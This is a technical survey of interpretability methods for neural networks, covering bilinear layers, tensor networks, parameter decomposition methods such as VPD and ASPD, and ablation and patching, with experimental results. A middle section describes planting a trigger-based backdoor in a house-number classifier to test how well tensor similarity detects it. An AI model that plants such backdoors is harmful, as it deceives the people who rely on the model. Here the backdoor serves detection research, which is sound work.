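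A harder test came from a 2023 challenge by Casper, an AI safety researcher, to work out how a digit classifier had been taught to label images "true" or "false". An image counted as true if it was close to one particular picture of a 1, or to the negative of that picture with light and dark swapped. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same labels and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target 1. This eigenvector covers both halves of the rule because the image's match with it is squared, so the picture and its negative both score highly. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to come from overfitting.

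The test was favourable to the method in two ways. The method does not work on the original network, which was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues recovered the rule from a bilinear substitute trained on the same labels. The rule also has almost exactly the form of a single squared reading, and a rule with several conditions might not separate so neatly. The substitute needed biases to learn the rule's threshold, and these can be included in the same analysis by adding a constant 1 to the input.

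An eigenvector can also mix several patterns. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts matched 1s with different slants. They expected such mixtures to be more common in language models, where each input contains only a few of the possible features.

### Flipping sentiment after "not"

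Unlike the outputs of a digit classifier, the outputs of an MLP in the middle of a language model have no obvious meanings, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find feature directions in the inputs and outputs of each MLP. They then calculated from the weights how each pair of input features contributes to each output feature.

A six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories has an output feature that is active after words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its largest interactions are between features for negation and features that promote negative words. Neither kind has much effect without the other. If the model would otherwise predict a negative word after "not", the output feature shifts the prediction towards a positive one.

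This is a product of two quantities, like x₁x₂, and the eigenvalues have the same pattern. One is 0.62, one is −0.66, and the rest are much smaller in magnitude. A feature for negative words activates both eigenvectors about equally on its own, so their contributions cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector's contribution is larger. The two eigenvectors together predicted the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on inputs where it was active.

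Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. They also report averages for the features of three language models with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, one eigenvector predicted its activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. These figures depend on the sparse autoencoder, though. In one experiment, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's decomposition is exact for any output direction, but the directions still come from the sparse autoencoder, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

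### Whether the architecture is worth changing

The method's practical use is limited because almost nobody trains bilinear language models, though its supporters argue that switching to them would reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Shazeer in which bilinear layers beat ReLU in language models and came close to SwiGLU, the gated function in many current models. In their own test with a six-layer model, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less training data. With equal computing time, the losses were nearly the same, at 1.336 for SwiGLU and 1.337 for the bilinear model.

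Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained models with 500 million parameters and replaced the nonlinear steps in both the MLPs and the attention. The altered model needed about 4% more data to match the standard one. Allowing for several caveats, Riggs estimates that it is between 15% worse and 10% better.

Pearce and colleagues also tried converting an existing model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), by gradually making the gate's nonlinear function linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. But the converted model's weights may not explain how the original model worked.

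The drawback looks small in these results, but none of them comes from a large model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) puts production models at tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. The survey also describes TensorLens, a method that writes an entire ordinary transformer as one large table of numbers. The table changes with every input, much as the matrix A[x] of a ReLU network changes with every region, so no single table describes the model on all inputs.

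### Several layers at once

A bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs, so two layers can multiply four inputs together and L layers can multiply 2ᴸ. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg applied the eigenvector method one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, and that direction has its own set of eigenvectors. With 300 dimensions per layer, two layers can give 90,000 eigenvectors for each digit. They concluded that the method alone was unlikely to be useful for very large models.

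*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) avoids this growth with tensor networks. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, so a matrix is a tensor with two. One could write a three-layer bilinear network as a single tensor with eight input indices and one output index, but with 256 dimensions and ten outputs, it would contain more than 10²⁰ numbers. A tensor network represents such a table as several small tables joined together, which in this case are the weights of the layers. Dooms and colleagues call their architecture a χ-net.

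The algorithm first rewrites each layer, starting from the input, so that its output directions are perpendicular and have equal strength. It moves the remaining factor into the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. Then, for each connection between two layers, it ranks directions by their importance to the whole network and drops the weakest. Applying SVD to each layer separately would miss this ranking, because a direction can be strong within one layer but have little effect on the final output. In a three-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, separate SVDs gave estimates of 83 to 229 dimensions for the connections, compared with 2 to 13 from the new algorithm.

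Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not lower this network's accuracy of about 85%. In the first two layers, about 90% of the remaining interactions, measured by size, were between a feature and the constant 1, which makes them linear. These layers mostly added up edge detectors and parts of digits, and the last layer did most of the multiplying. The multiplying is still necessary, since a purely linear model scores only 23% on this task.

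Dooms and colleagues report that χ-nets with one to four layers are 1.5 to 2.2 points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth, although they describe the accuracy of χ-nets as equal to that of ordinary networks.

### Do two networks compute the same function?

No efficient method can determine in general whether two ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers compute the same function, unless P = NP. For networks made only of multiplications and additions, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, reduce the question to a calculation like the cosine between two vectors and call the result tensor similarity.

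Comparing weights directly can miss that two neurons compute the same function. One neuron might read x₁ with W and x₂ with V, while another does the reverse. Both compute x₁x₂, but their Q matrices have the 1 in opposite corners, so the cosine between them is 0. Averaging each matrix with its transpose puts ½ in both of those corners, and the cosine becomes 1. Tensor similarity does the same averaging for networks of any depth, over every order in which the inputs can appear. The result is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The method works through the layers one at a time, so it never builds the full tensor.

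The version used in the experiments also measures how well the two networks' outputs agree on average over Gaussian inputs, and it is calculated from the weights without sampling any inputs.

To test it, they planted a backdoor in a classifier of house numbers by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images 9. The trained network classified 96% of stamped images as 9, while its accuracy on normal images stayed at 81%. They then compared saved copies of the network from before and after the backdoor. The table shows how much more similar copies from the same period were than copies from different periods, so a higher number means a clearer signal.

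| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between the raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without using stamped images and traced it to the right digit. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave a stronger signal but requires already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needed a copy of the network from before the attack, which someone checking a finished model may not have. It also did not find the trigger, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their evidence for detecting changes is more thorough than their evidence for tracing them to particular components.

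They also measured the similarity between copies of a network saved during training. By this measure, a bilinear network learning modular addition kept reorganising after it had reached perfect accuracy on new examples. In a two-layer attention-only language model, the measure separated training into distinct stages, while comparisons of raw weights or of outputs on real text distinguished only the earliest copies from the rest.

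Tensor similarity is a strict standard because it compares networks on random inputs. Two networks that agree on every real photograph can differ on noise, and the measure counts those differences even when they are harmless. It does not compare the order of the steps, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways through their layers get a score of 1.

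## Splitting the weights into components that are rarely needed

Singular vectors and eigenvectors are computed from the weights alone, so they are the same for every input. Yet most of what a large network has learned is irrelevant to any one input. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a language model that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Removing the fact from those weights should change the output only on text that requires it.

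Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that look for removable parts of this kind. They write the weights as a sum of pieces,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

and train the pieces until the network needs only a few of them on any one input. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has dimensions. They also depend on data, because the test of whether the network needs a piece is its output on real inputs.

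### Four requirements

In the current form of the method, the pieces should add up to the network's weights, and each piece should be as simple as possible. The network should need as few pieces as possible on each input, and removing any mixture of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

Without the requirement of simplicity, the whole network would count as one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why any mixture of the unneeded pieces is allowed by describing a false decomposition. For every training input, one could invent a small set of weights that gives the right output on that input, and mark it as needed only there. One last piece, marked as never needed, would make the pieces sum to the network's weights. These pieces would reproduce every output, but they would be a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. Testing mixtures rules out this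 decomposition, because switching on the weights invented for other inputs would make the output wrong.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. If two prompts need different sets of components, a network with both sets switched on should still give the right output on both prompts.

### A worked example

Let W be the identity on a plane, and suppose the rest of the network depends on W's exact output. We can split W into e₁e₁ᵀ, which keeps the first coordinate, and e₂e₂ᵀ, which keeps the second. On the input e₁ = (1, 0), the second piece outputs zero, so removing it changes nothing. The network needs only one piece on this input, and at most two on any input.

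W also equals ⅔(u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ + u₃u₃ᵀ), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three arrows 120° apart that represented colours earlier. On the input u₁, the first piece outputs ⅔u₁. Each of the other two has an inner product of −½ with the input, so they output −⅓u₂ and −⅓u₃, which add up to the remaining ⅓u₁. Removing both makes the output a third too short, and removing only one tilts it by 19°. All three pieces therefore count as needed, so a penalty on the number of needed pieces favours the split by coordinates.

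A weaker rule, which only required the right output with all the unneeded pieces switched off, would favour a split that fails when some of them are on. Suppose the inputs are always u₁, u₂ or u₃, and drop the factor ⅔. Each input then needs only one piece to give exactly the right output, whereas the split by coordinates needs both its pieces on u₂ and u₃. The three pieces add up to 1.5W, but a fourth piece, −½W, corrects the sum, and the weaker rule would always leave it switched off. Testing mixtures, with some unneeded pieces on, reveals the error. On u₁, the output is ½u₁ with the first and fourth pieces on, and 1.5u₁ with the first three on. The weaker rule would also favour adding a piece for every new direction in the data, which is how feature splitting arises in transcoders.

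Splitting a plane into three pieces can still be correct if a later step makes the pieces removable. In the colour example, each piece reads one colour's arrow, and on pure red the ReLU sets the readings for green and blue to zero. Removing the green and blue pieces, in full or in part, doesn't change the ReLU's output, so the network needs only the red piece for this input.

### Three versions of the method

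Braun and colleagues called their first version attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network. For every input, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output. It kept the k components with the largest estimates, ran the network on their sum alone, and trained them to reproduce the original output. Two further penalties made all the components sum to the original weights and kept each one's rank low. APD recovered the known mechanisms, with a small error, in three toy networks. In the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, for example, it found one component for each feature.

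*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults of APD. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and APD works only within a narrow range of settings. APD also uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and these estimates are often poor.

Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which need far less memory. It replaces k and the gradients with small trained networks, one per piece, that predict how much of the piece can be removed on a given input. SPD checks these predictions by removing random amounts of the pieces. It worked on APD's toy networks and on two harder ones where APD struggled.

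One of the harder networks has an identity matrix inserted into a plane that holds five features. SPD split this matrix into two components that the network always needs, rather than one for each feature. This agrees with the worked example, since nothing after the identity matrix removes the interference.

Random removals seldom include the worst combination, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random removals only, a deliberate search found combinations that did much more damage. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), includes such a search in training. It also adds a penalty on pieces that the network needs too often.

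### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Piece c reads the direction v_c and writes the direction u_c. The remainder Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and Δ always sum exactly to the original weights. VPD treats Δ as unneeded on every input, so the pieces must account for all of the computation.

A separate transformer reads the original network's activations and gives each piece a causal importance g at each token, from 0 if the piece can be removed entirely to 1 if it has to stay in full. This transformer's listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with it.

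VPD then multiplies each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r lies between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, and if g is 0.4, it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The remainder gets a mask too, with g fixed at 0.

One way to choose r is to draw it at random. The other is adversarial ablation, in which an optimiser repeatedly adjusts r to make the masked network's output as wrong as possible. During training, this search takes three steps for each update of the pieces and carries its results over to the next batch of text.

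In the table, D(r) is the KL divergence between the outputs of the original network and the masked network. Training minimises the weighted sum of the five terms.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random removal | D(r) for random r | 0.5 |
| Adversarial removal | largest D(r) that the search finds | 0.5 |
| Importance | average over tokens of Σ g_cᵖ | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | average over tokens of Σ g_cᵖ · log₂(1 + n_c) | 0.0001 |
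| Remainder | average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The sums run over all pieces, and n_c is the total of g_cᵖ for piece c over the batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. For an importance of 0.1, g_cᵖ is 0.01 at p = 2 but about 0.40 at p = 0.4, so the penalty on small importances becomes much larger and pushes them to exactly zero.

The frequency term favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece is fully needed at 1,000 tokens in a batch, 500 for each job. Splitting it into two specialised pieces leaves the importance term unchanged, since the total is still 1,000, but lowers the frequency total from 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970, to 1,000 × log₂ 501, or about 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of the frequency term largely by trial and error, and say they lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is.

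Some mechanisms need more than one piece. Moving a point around a circle by a fixed angle, as in adding four days to a weekday, is a map of rank two, so it takes two pieces that the network always needs together. The individual pieces mean little, since many different pairs add up to the same map. VPD therefore has an optional last step that merges pieces into groups to lower the cost

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α·rᵢ)

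where k is the number of groups, sᵢ the number of tokens that need group i, rᵢ its rank and α a constant that the researcher sets. Merging two pieces saves on naming them separately, but costs more whenever the network needs one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because most single pieces already seemed interpretable.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

VPD decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces allowed, 9,972 were still alive at the end of training, meaning their average causal importance was above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 pieces at each token, about 2% of the live ones.

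The table shows the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) when it runs on the pieces alone. The last column gives the share of the original training computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
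| Pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 makes the model only as good as it was after an eighth of its training, so the pieces that VPD marks as needed are missing a good part of what it learned later. Few decompositions report this equivalent share of training. The one result that Bushnaq and colleagues found for comparison is 10%, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, a very different model.

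Many pieces respond to one recognisable kind of text. In the second attention layer, one responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another to the word "it". Pieces in attention layers usually span several heads. One pair makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens, and removing its query half sharply reduced this behaviour. The model needs this query piece at 96.7% of tokens and the matching key piece at 99.8%, so not all pieces are rarely needed.

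Researchers can keep only the pieces that matter for a single prediction and draw an attribution graph of how they influence one another. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes such a graph for the word "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One route carries a signal for "female" forward from "princess", and another detects the verb "lost" and promotes words like "her". The graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them, so a graph alone isn't enough to recompute the output.

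Another of these graphs shows how much the choice of masks matters. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention pieces of the second layer from the model lowers this to 0.015. In the graph, the same removal lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but if the masks are set to the causal importances, the probability stays at about 1, as if those pieces didn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues also built a graph with masks set this way. It had only 14 pieces and predicted the bracket correctly, but it failed completely under adversarial masks.

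### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four of the model's MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active units, under each of three ways of counting what is active. However, the comparison gives VPD an advantage, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations.

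They therefore trained new transcoders on the final output as well. Under these matched conditions, VPD no longer did better. With 16 active units per layer, transcoders that received the original model's activations as input raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. The same kind of transcoder raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each layer instead received the slightly wrong activations produced by the replacements before it. Transcoders trained on those slightly wrong activations also did badly when they received the original ones, raising the loss by 1.6 to 2.2.

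VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every test. The transcoders had apparently learned to make up for particular errors, whereas VPD's components are parts of the original matrices and still pass through the original neurons. This stability is better evidence for VPD than its lead in the first comparison.

They also checked for feature splitting by varying the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many. The network used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time, by a slightly different count from the one above, while transcoders used nearly all their available units, whether there were 4,000 or 32,000. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57% of units had more than one close match in the large one, which is a sign of splitting. The same comparison between VPD's smallest and largest runs gave 2.7%. That figure is harder to interpret because VPD's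 pieces differed a lot between runs, so few would have had several matches anyway.

### How far the pieces can be removed

VPD does least well on the requirement about removing any mixture of unneeded pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition with new adversarial searches of increasing length, which could change only what VPD had marked as unneeded.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence from the original model |
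|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 search steps, the model still writes partly sensible text, but after 160 its predictions have almost nothing in common with the original model's. The longer search therefore finds mixtures of supposedly unneeded components that matter a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would rule out decompositions that most people would accept. In a network with superposition, the unneeded pieces each add a little interference. Suppose 1,000 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some reading, with random signs. Their total is typically about 0.3, which the network can tolerate. An adversary that keeps the positive ones and removes the negative ones raises the total to about 5. No one studying or editing the network would arrive at this mixture by accident. Bushnaq and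 colleagues suggest requiring only that a decomposition withstand the removals that people might perform, on the inputs those people care about.

To stop the search from exploiting random interference, they make it use the same r for every text in a batch, so an effective r has to exploit a flaw that recurs across many inputs. The searches in the table already worked under this restriction, with one r for 128 texts of 512 tokens each. With nearly 39,000 values to adjust, the search could still have fitted itself partly to those texts, but random interference seems unlikely to explain the whole failure. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition less robust than they would like and expect that much better results are possible. They don't know how robust a decomposition must be before researchers can safely combine explanations of single prompts.

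### Editing a model through its pieces

If a piece reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in one MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one piece's write direction with the negative of the output vector for the letter "o", because its read direction gives a negative value on emoticons and the two minus signs cancel. The edited model then tended to complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

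Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, both in the text around emoticons and elsewhere. With only ten examples, LoRA caused fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more in other text. They describe the example as cherry-picked and the edit as the first technique they tried. The edit shows that the piece's label is roughly accurate, but it has no clear advantage over LoRA as a way of changing a model when enough training examples are available.

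### Decomposing only what one task needs

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) avoids the compute needed to decompose a whole model by finding only the pieces that process a chosen set of target texts. The method trains on these texts and ordinary text together. On the target texts, an adversary can remove the remainder Δ, so the pieces must produce the output without it. On ordinary text, the remainder always stays on and handles everything else. The penalty on needed pieces applies to both kinds of text, so a piece that mainly serves ordinary text incurs less penalty if it is left in the remainder.

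The decomposition must also be trained on ordinary text because the target texts cover only a few directions of activation space and leave it unconstrained in the others. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on the target texts alone, the components reproduced the target outputs, but removing any of them badly disrupted the model on other text.

They first ran the method on the four-layer model with only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd", and found 77 pieces. They then decomposed each prompt separately, and 69 of the 77 strongly matched a piece from at least one of those runs: 18 matched only numpy pieces, 19 only pandas pieces, and 32 both. Two runs on both prompts together, with different random starting points, also gave similar pieces. The full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 pieces on the same prompts. The targeted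 method finds fewer partly because it merges pieces that always act together on the target texts.

A broader run targeted CSS, the language that sets the layout of web pages. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made of these pieces alone behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, compared with 2 or more on other languages. On English, it mostly predicted "the". Some pieces were surprisingly specific, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it worsened only the model's predictions for CSS.

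Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small. Removing the pieces specific to one library erased its abbreviation and left the predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. They also swapped the write directions within two pairs of matching pieces, one pair in an attention layer and the other in the MLP of the same layer, and rescaled them to match the strength of their readings. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its other predictions barely changed. The swap is stronger evidence than the removal, because the pieces were not trained to be rewirable. However, they tried only these two pairs, and the task was easy because it involved short memorised phrases.

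All these methods can miss mechanisms that duplicate one another. If two pieces do the same job and either is enough, the penalty on needed pieces favours marking one of them as unneeded. In the targeted method, that piece can end up in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such cases by removing a piece from both the full model and the model made only of needed pieces. If only the second model performs worse, something in the remainder was doing the same job.

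In a toy transformer trained to copy a token in two separate ways, the decomposition missed many of the copying pieces. The numpy and pandas decomposition seemed complete, but the one for CSS showed early signs of missing some pieces. Such gaps would be a problem for anyone trying to erase a fact from a model, because they would need to find every copy of it.

### Tying the pieces to activations

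Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to make parameter decomposition work in larger models. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and the weight pieces together. Each piece has a partner among the autoencoder's features, and the piece is on exactly when its partner is active. The pieces rebuild the output of one weight matrix as

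ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if piece c is on and 0 if it is off. The training minimises the error in ŷ and the autoencoder's own reconstruction error. VPD, in contrast, learns only from the model's final output, which may react very little to one matrix in a deep model.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. The table's first two result columns are from a test in which a language model picks the odd one out of five examples, so guessing scores 0.20. The last two measure how precisely removing the pieces most closely linked to a chosen activation feature changes that feature, relative to removing random pieces, which scores 1.

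| Model and matrix | Odd one out, ASPD | Odd one out, VPD | Editing, ASPD | Editing, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models, and adding a local error term raised its odd-one-out scores only to 0.25 and 0.24. These results count against VPD, but its developers had decomposed every matrix of their model together, and decomposing one matrix of a deep model may be harder for it. A transcoder fitted to the single matrix did about as well as ASPD on Qwen (0.60) and much worse on Gemma (0.29).

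Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces. They looked for a known circuit that handles sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found pieces for several of its known steps, including detecting the repeated name. Removing one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern through which the model avoids repeating "John".

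ASPD reaches larger models partly by dropping two of the four requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the weights, and training never tests mixtures of the pieces that are off. Cao and colleagues tried both requirements and left them out because the results were mixed or worse. In the worked example with the identity matrix, ASPD's reconstruction error would be zero for the cheating split, in which each of the three inputs has its own piece. The pieces may be easy to read and useful for editing, but this does not show that the network's computation is divided into the same parts.

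### Whether such pieces exist

All these methods assume that a network uses different parts on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues take this for granted, since the methods could not decompose a network that used all its parts on every input. They add in a footnote that calling the components a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Braun and colleagues expressed the same reservation in the paper that introduced the approach. Toy networks cannot show whether other networks have such mechanisms, because the researchers built the toy networks to contain them.

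If a large network had one correct set of pieces, separate runs of VPD ought to find roughly the same set. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD several times from different random starting points and matched each piece to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity between matched pieces, compared as whole matrices, was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. The write directions alone scored 0.48 and the read directions 0.52. Transcoders trained on the final output scored somewhat lower than these directions (0.35 to 0.44), but ordinary transcoders, trained layer by layer, scored 0.61 to 0.81.

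Some disagreement is harmless, since many pairs of pieces can add up to the same rank-two map. Grouping the pieces should remove this disagreement, but the groups scored only 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune the grouping carefully, so the real agreement may be higher. They also suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions and no single correct one. In that case, a piece could still help predict or edit a model's behaviour, but it would be wrong to call it the mechanism behind that behaviour.

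## Intervening on a component to test whether the network uses it

Even if a network has many equally good decompositions, researchers can test whether it depends on a particular part by changing the activation and seeing whether the output changes. Between 2016 and 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers trained simple classifiers to read grammar and sentence length from activations, and built a long catalogue of what activations contain. But finding information in an activation doesn't show that the network uses it, because later layers may ignore it, as BERT seemed to do with parts of speech.

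The change should also be selective. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits models that predict how an environment will change, and compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

### Three ways to remove a component

An ablation removes the information a component carries about the current input. Zero ablation sets the component to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input. The table shows all three applied to a neuron h, which a later step turns into the output y.

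| Neuron's values | Later step | Normal output | Zero | Mean | Another input's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 5 | y = h | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | y = h² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | y = h, on an input where h = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 or −1 |

The constant neuron in the top row gives the later step no information about the input, but zero ablation makes it look important. In the middle row, the later step uses only the neuron's square, which is always 1. Mean ablation makes this neuron look important too, because it replaces the neuron's value with the average, 0, which the neuron never takes. The output depends on the input through h only in the bottom row.

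*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. In a transformer, every component writes to the residual stream, so setting even an irrelevant one to zero can give later components unfamiliar inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) had to keep more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation, and explains the difference this way. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with the constant that harms the model's performance least. In the middle row this would be 1 or −1, which leaves the output unchanged.

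The choice also affects the scores of circuits, the sets of components that researchers think carry out a task. Arora and colleagues score a circuit C in a model M by

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a measure of performance, m(C) is its value with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(∅) is its value with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the circuit scores 3. If ablating everything gives 0, the circuit's score is 0.75, but if it gives 2, the score is 0.5.

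The choice of replacement values can greatly change a circuit's score. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by giving every connection outside the circuit its value from another prompt. When averages were used instead, the circuits for completing Python documentation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

Ablation can also miss a component that the network uses, because other components may take over its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a search for such backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 when outputs were replaced with zeros and 0.753 with averages (0.5 is chance). A ranking that accounts for other ablated heads reached 0.941 to 0.974, regardless of the replacement used.

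### Patching one direction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats patching as another name for resample ablation. The method can show what information a component carries. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activation on this prompt, then insert it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

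To test a single direction within a layer, they replace only the part of the activation that lies along it:

patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Here h is the activation on the current input, h′ is the activation on the other input, and v is a direction of length one. The patch replaces the component of h along v with that of h′ and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. For a plane or larger subspace, researchers do the same for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

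### A patch that creates its own pathway

Such a patch can succeed along a direction that the network does not use. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network's output depends only on the second, with y = h₂. The activations are (1, 0) on input A and (−1, 0) on input B, so the output is 0 on both.

Now suppose we patch from B into A along v = (1, 1)/√2. The readings along v are 0.71 for A and −0.71 for B, so the patch subtracts (1, 1) from A's activation. The result is (0, −1), and the output moves from 0 to −1. Patching from A into B gives (0, 1) and an output of 1. But the network doesn't use the difference between A and B to choose its output, because h₂ is 0 on both inputs and the output doesn't depend on h₁. The patching results alone would wrongly suggest that the network stores this difference along v and uses it.

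The direction v combines a neuron h₁, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a neuron h₂, which affects the output but never varies. Patching along v therefore uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂. Patching either neuron alone, or the whole layer, leaves the output at 0.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in language models. MLP activations have many dimensions in which it could arise. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect the MLP's output.

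Their main example was the Mary and John task, which Cao and colleagues used to test their weight pieces. The right answer is the name that appears only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, and an earlier study had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream after layer 8, so that patching would swap the position signal. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. In the table, a drop above 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one.

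| Patched part | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of it that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
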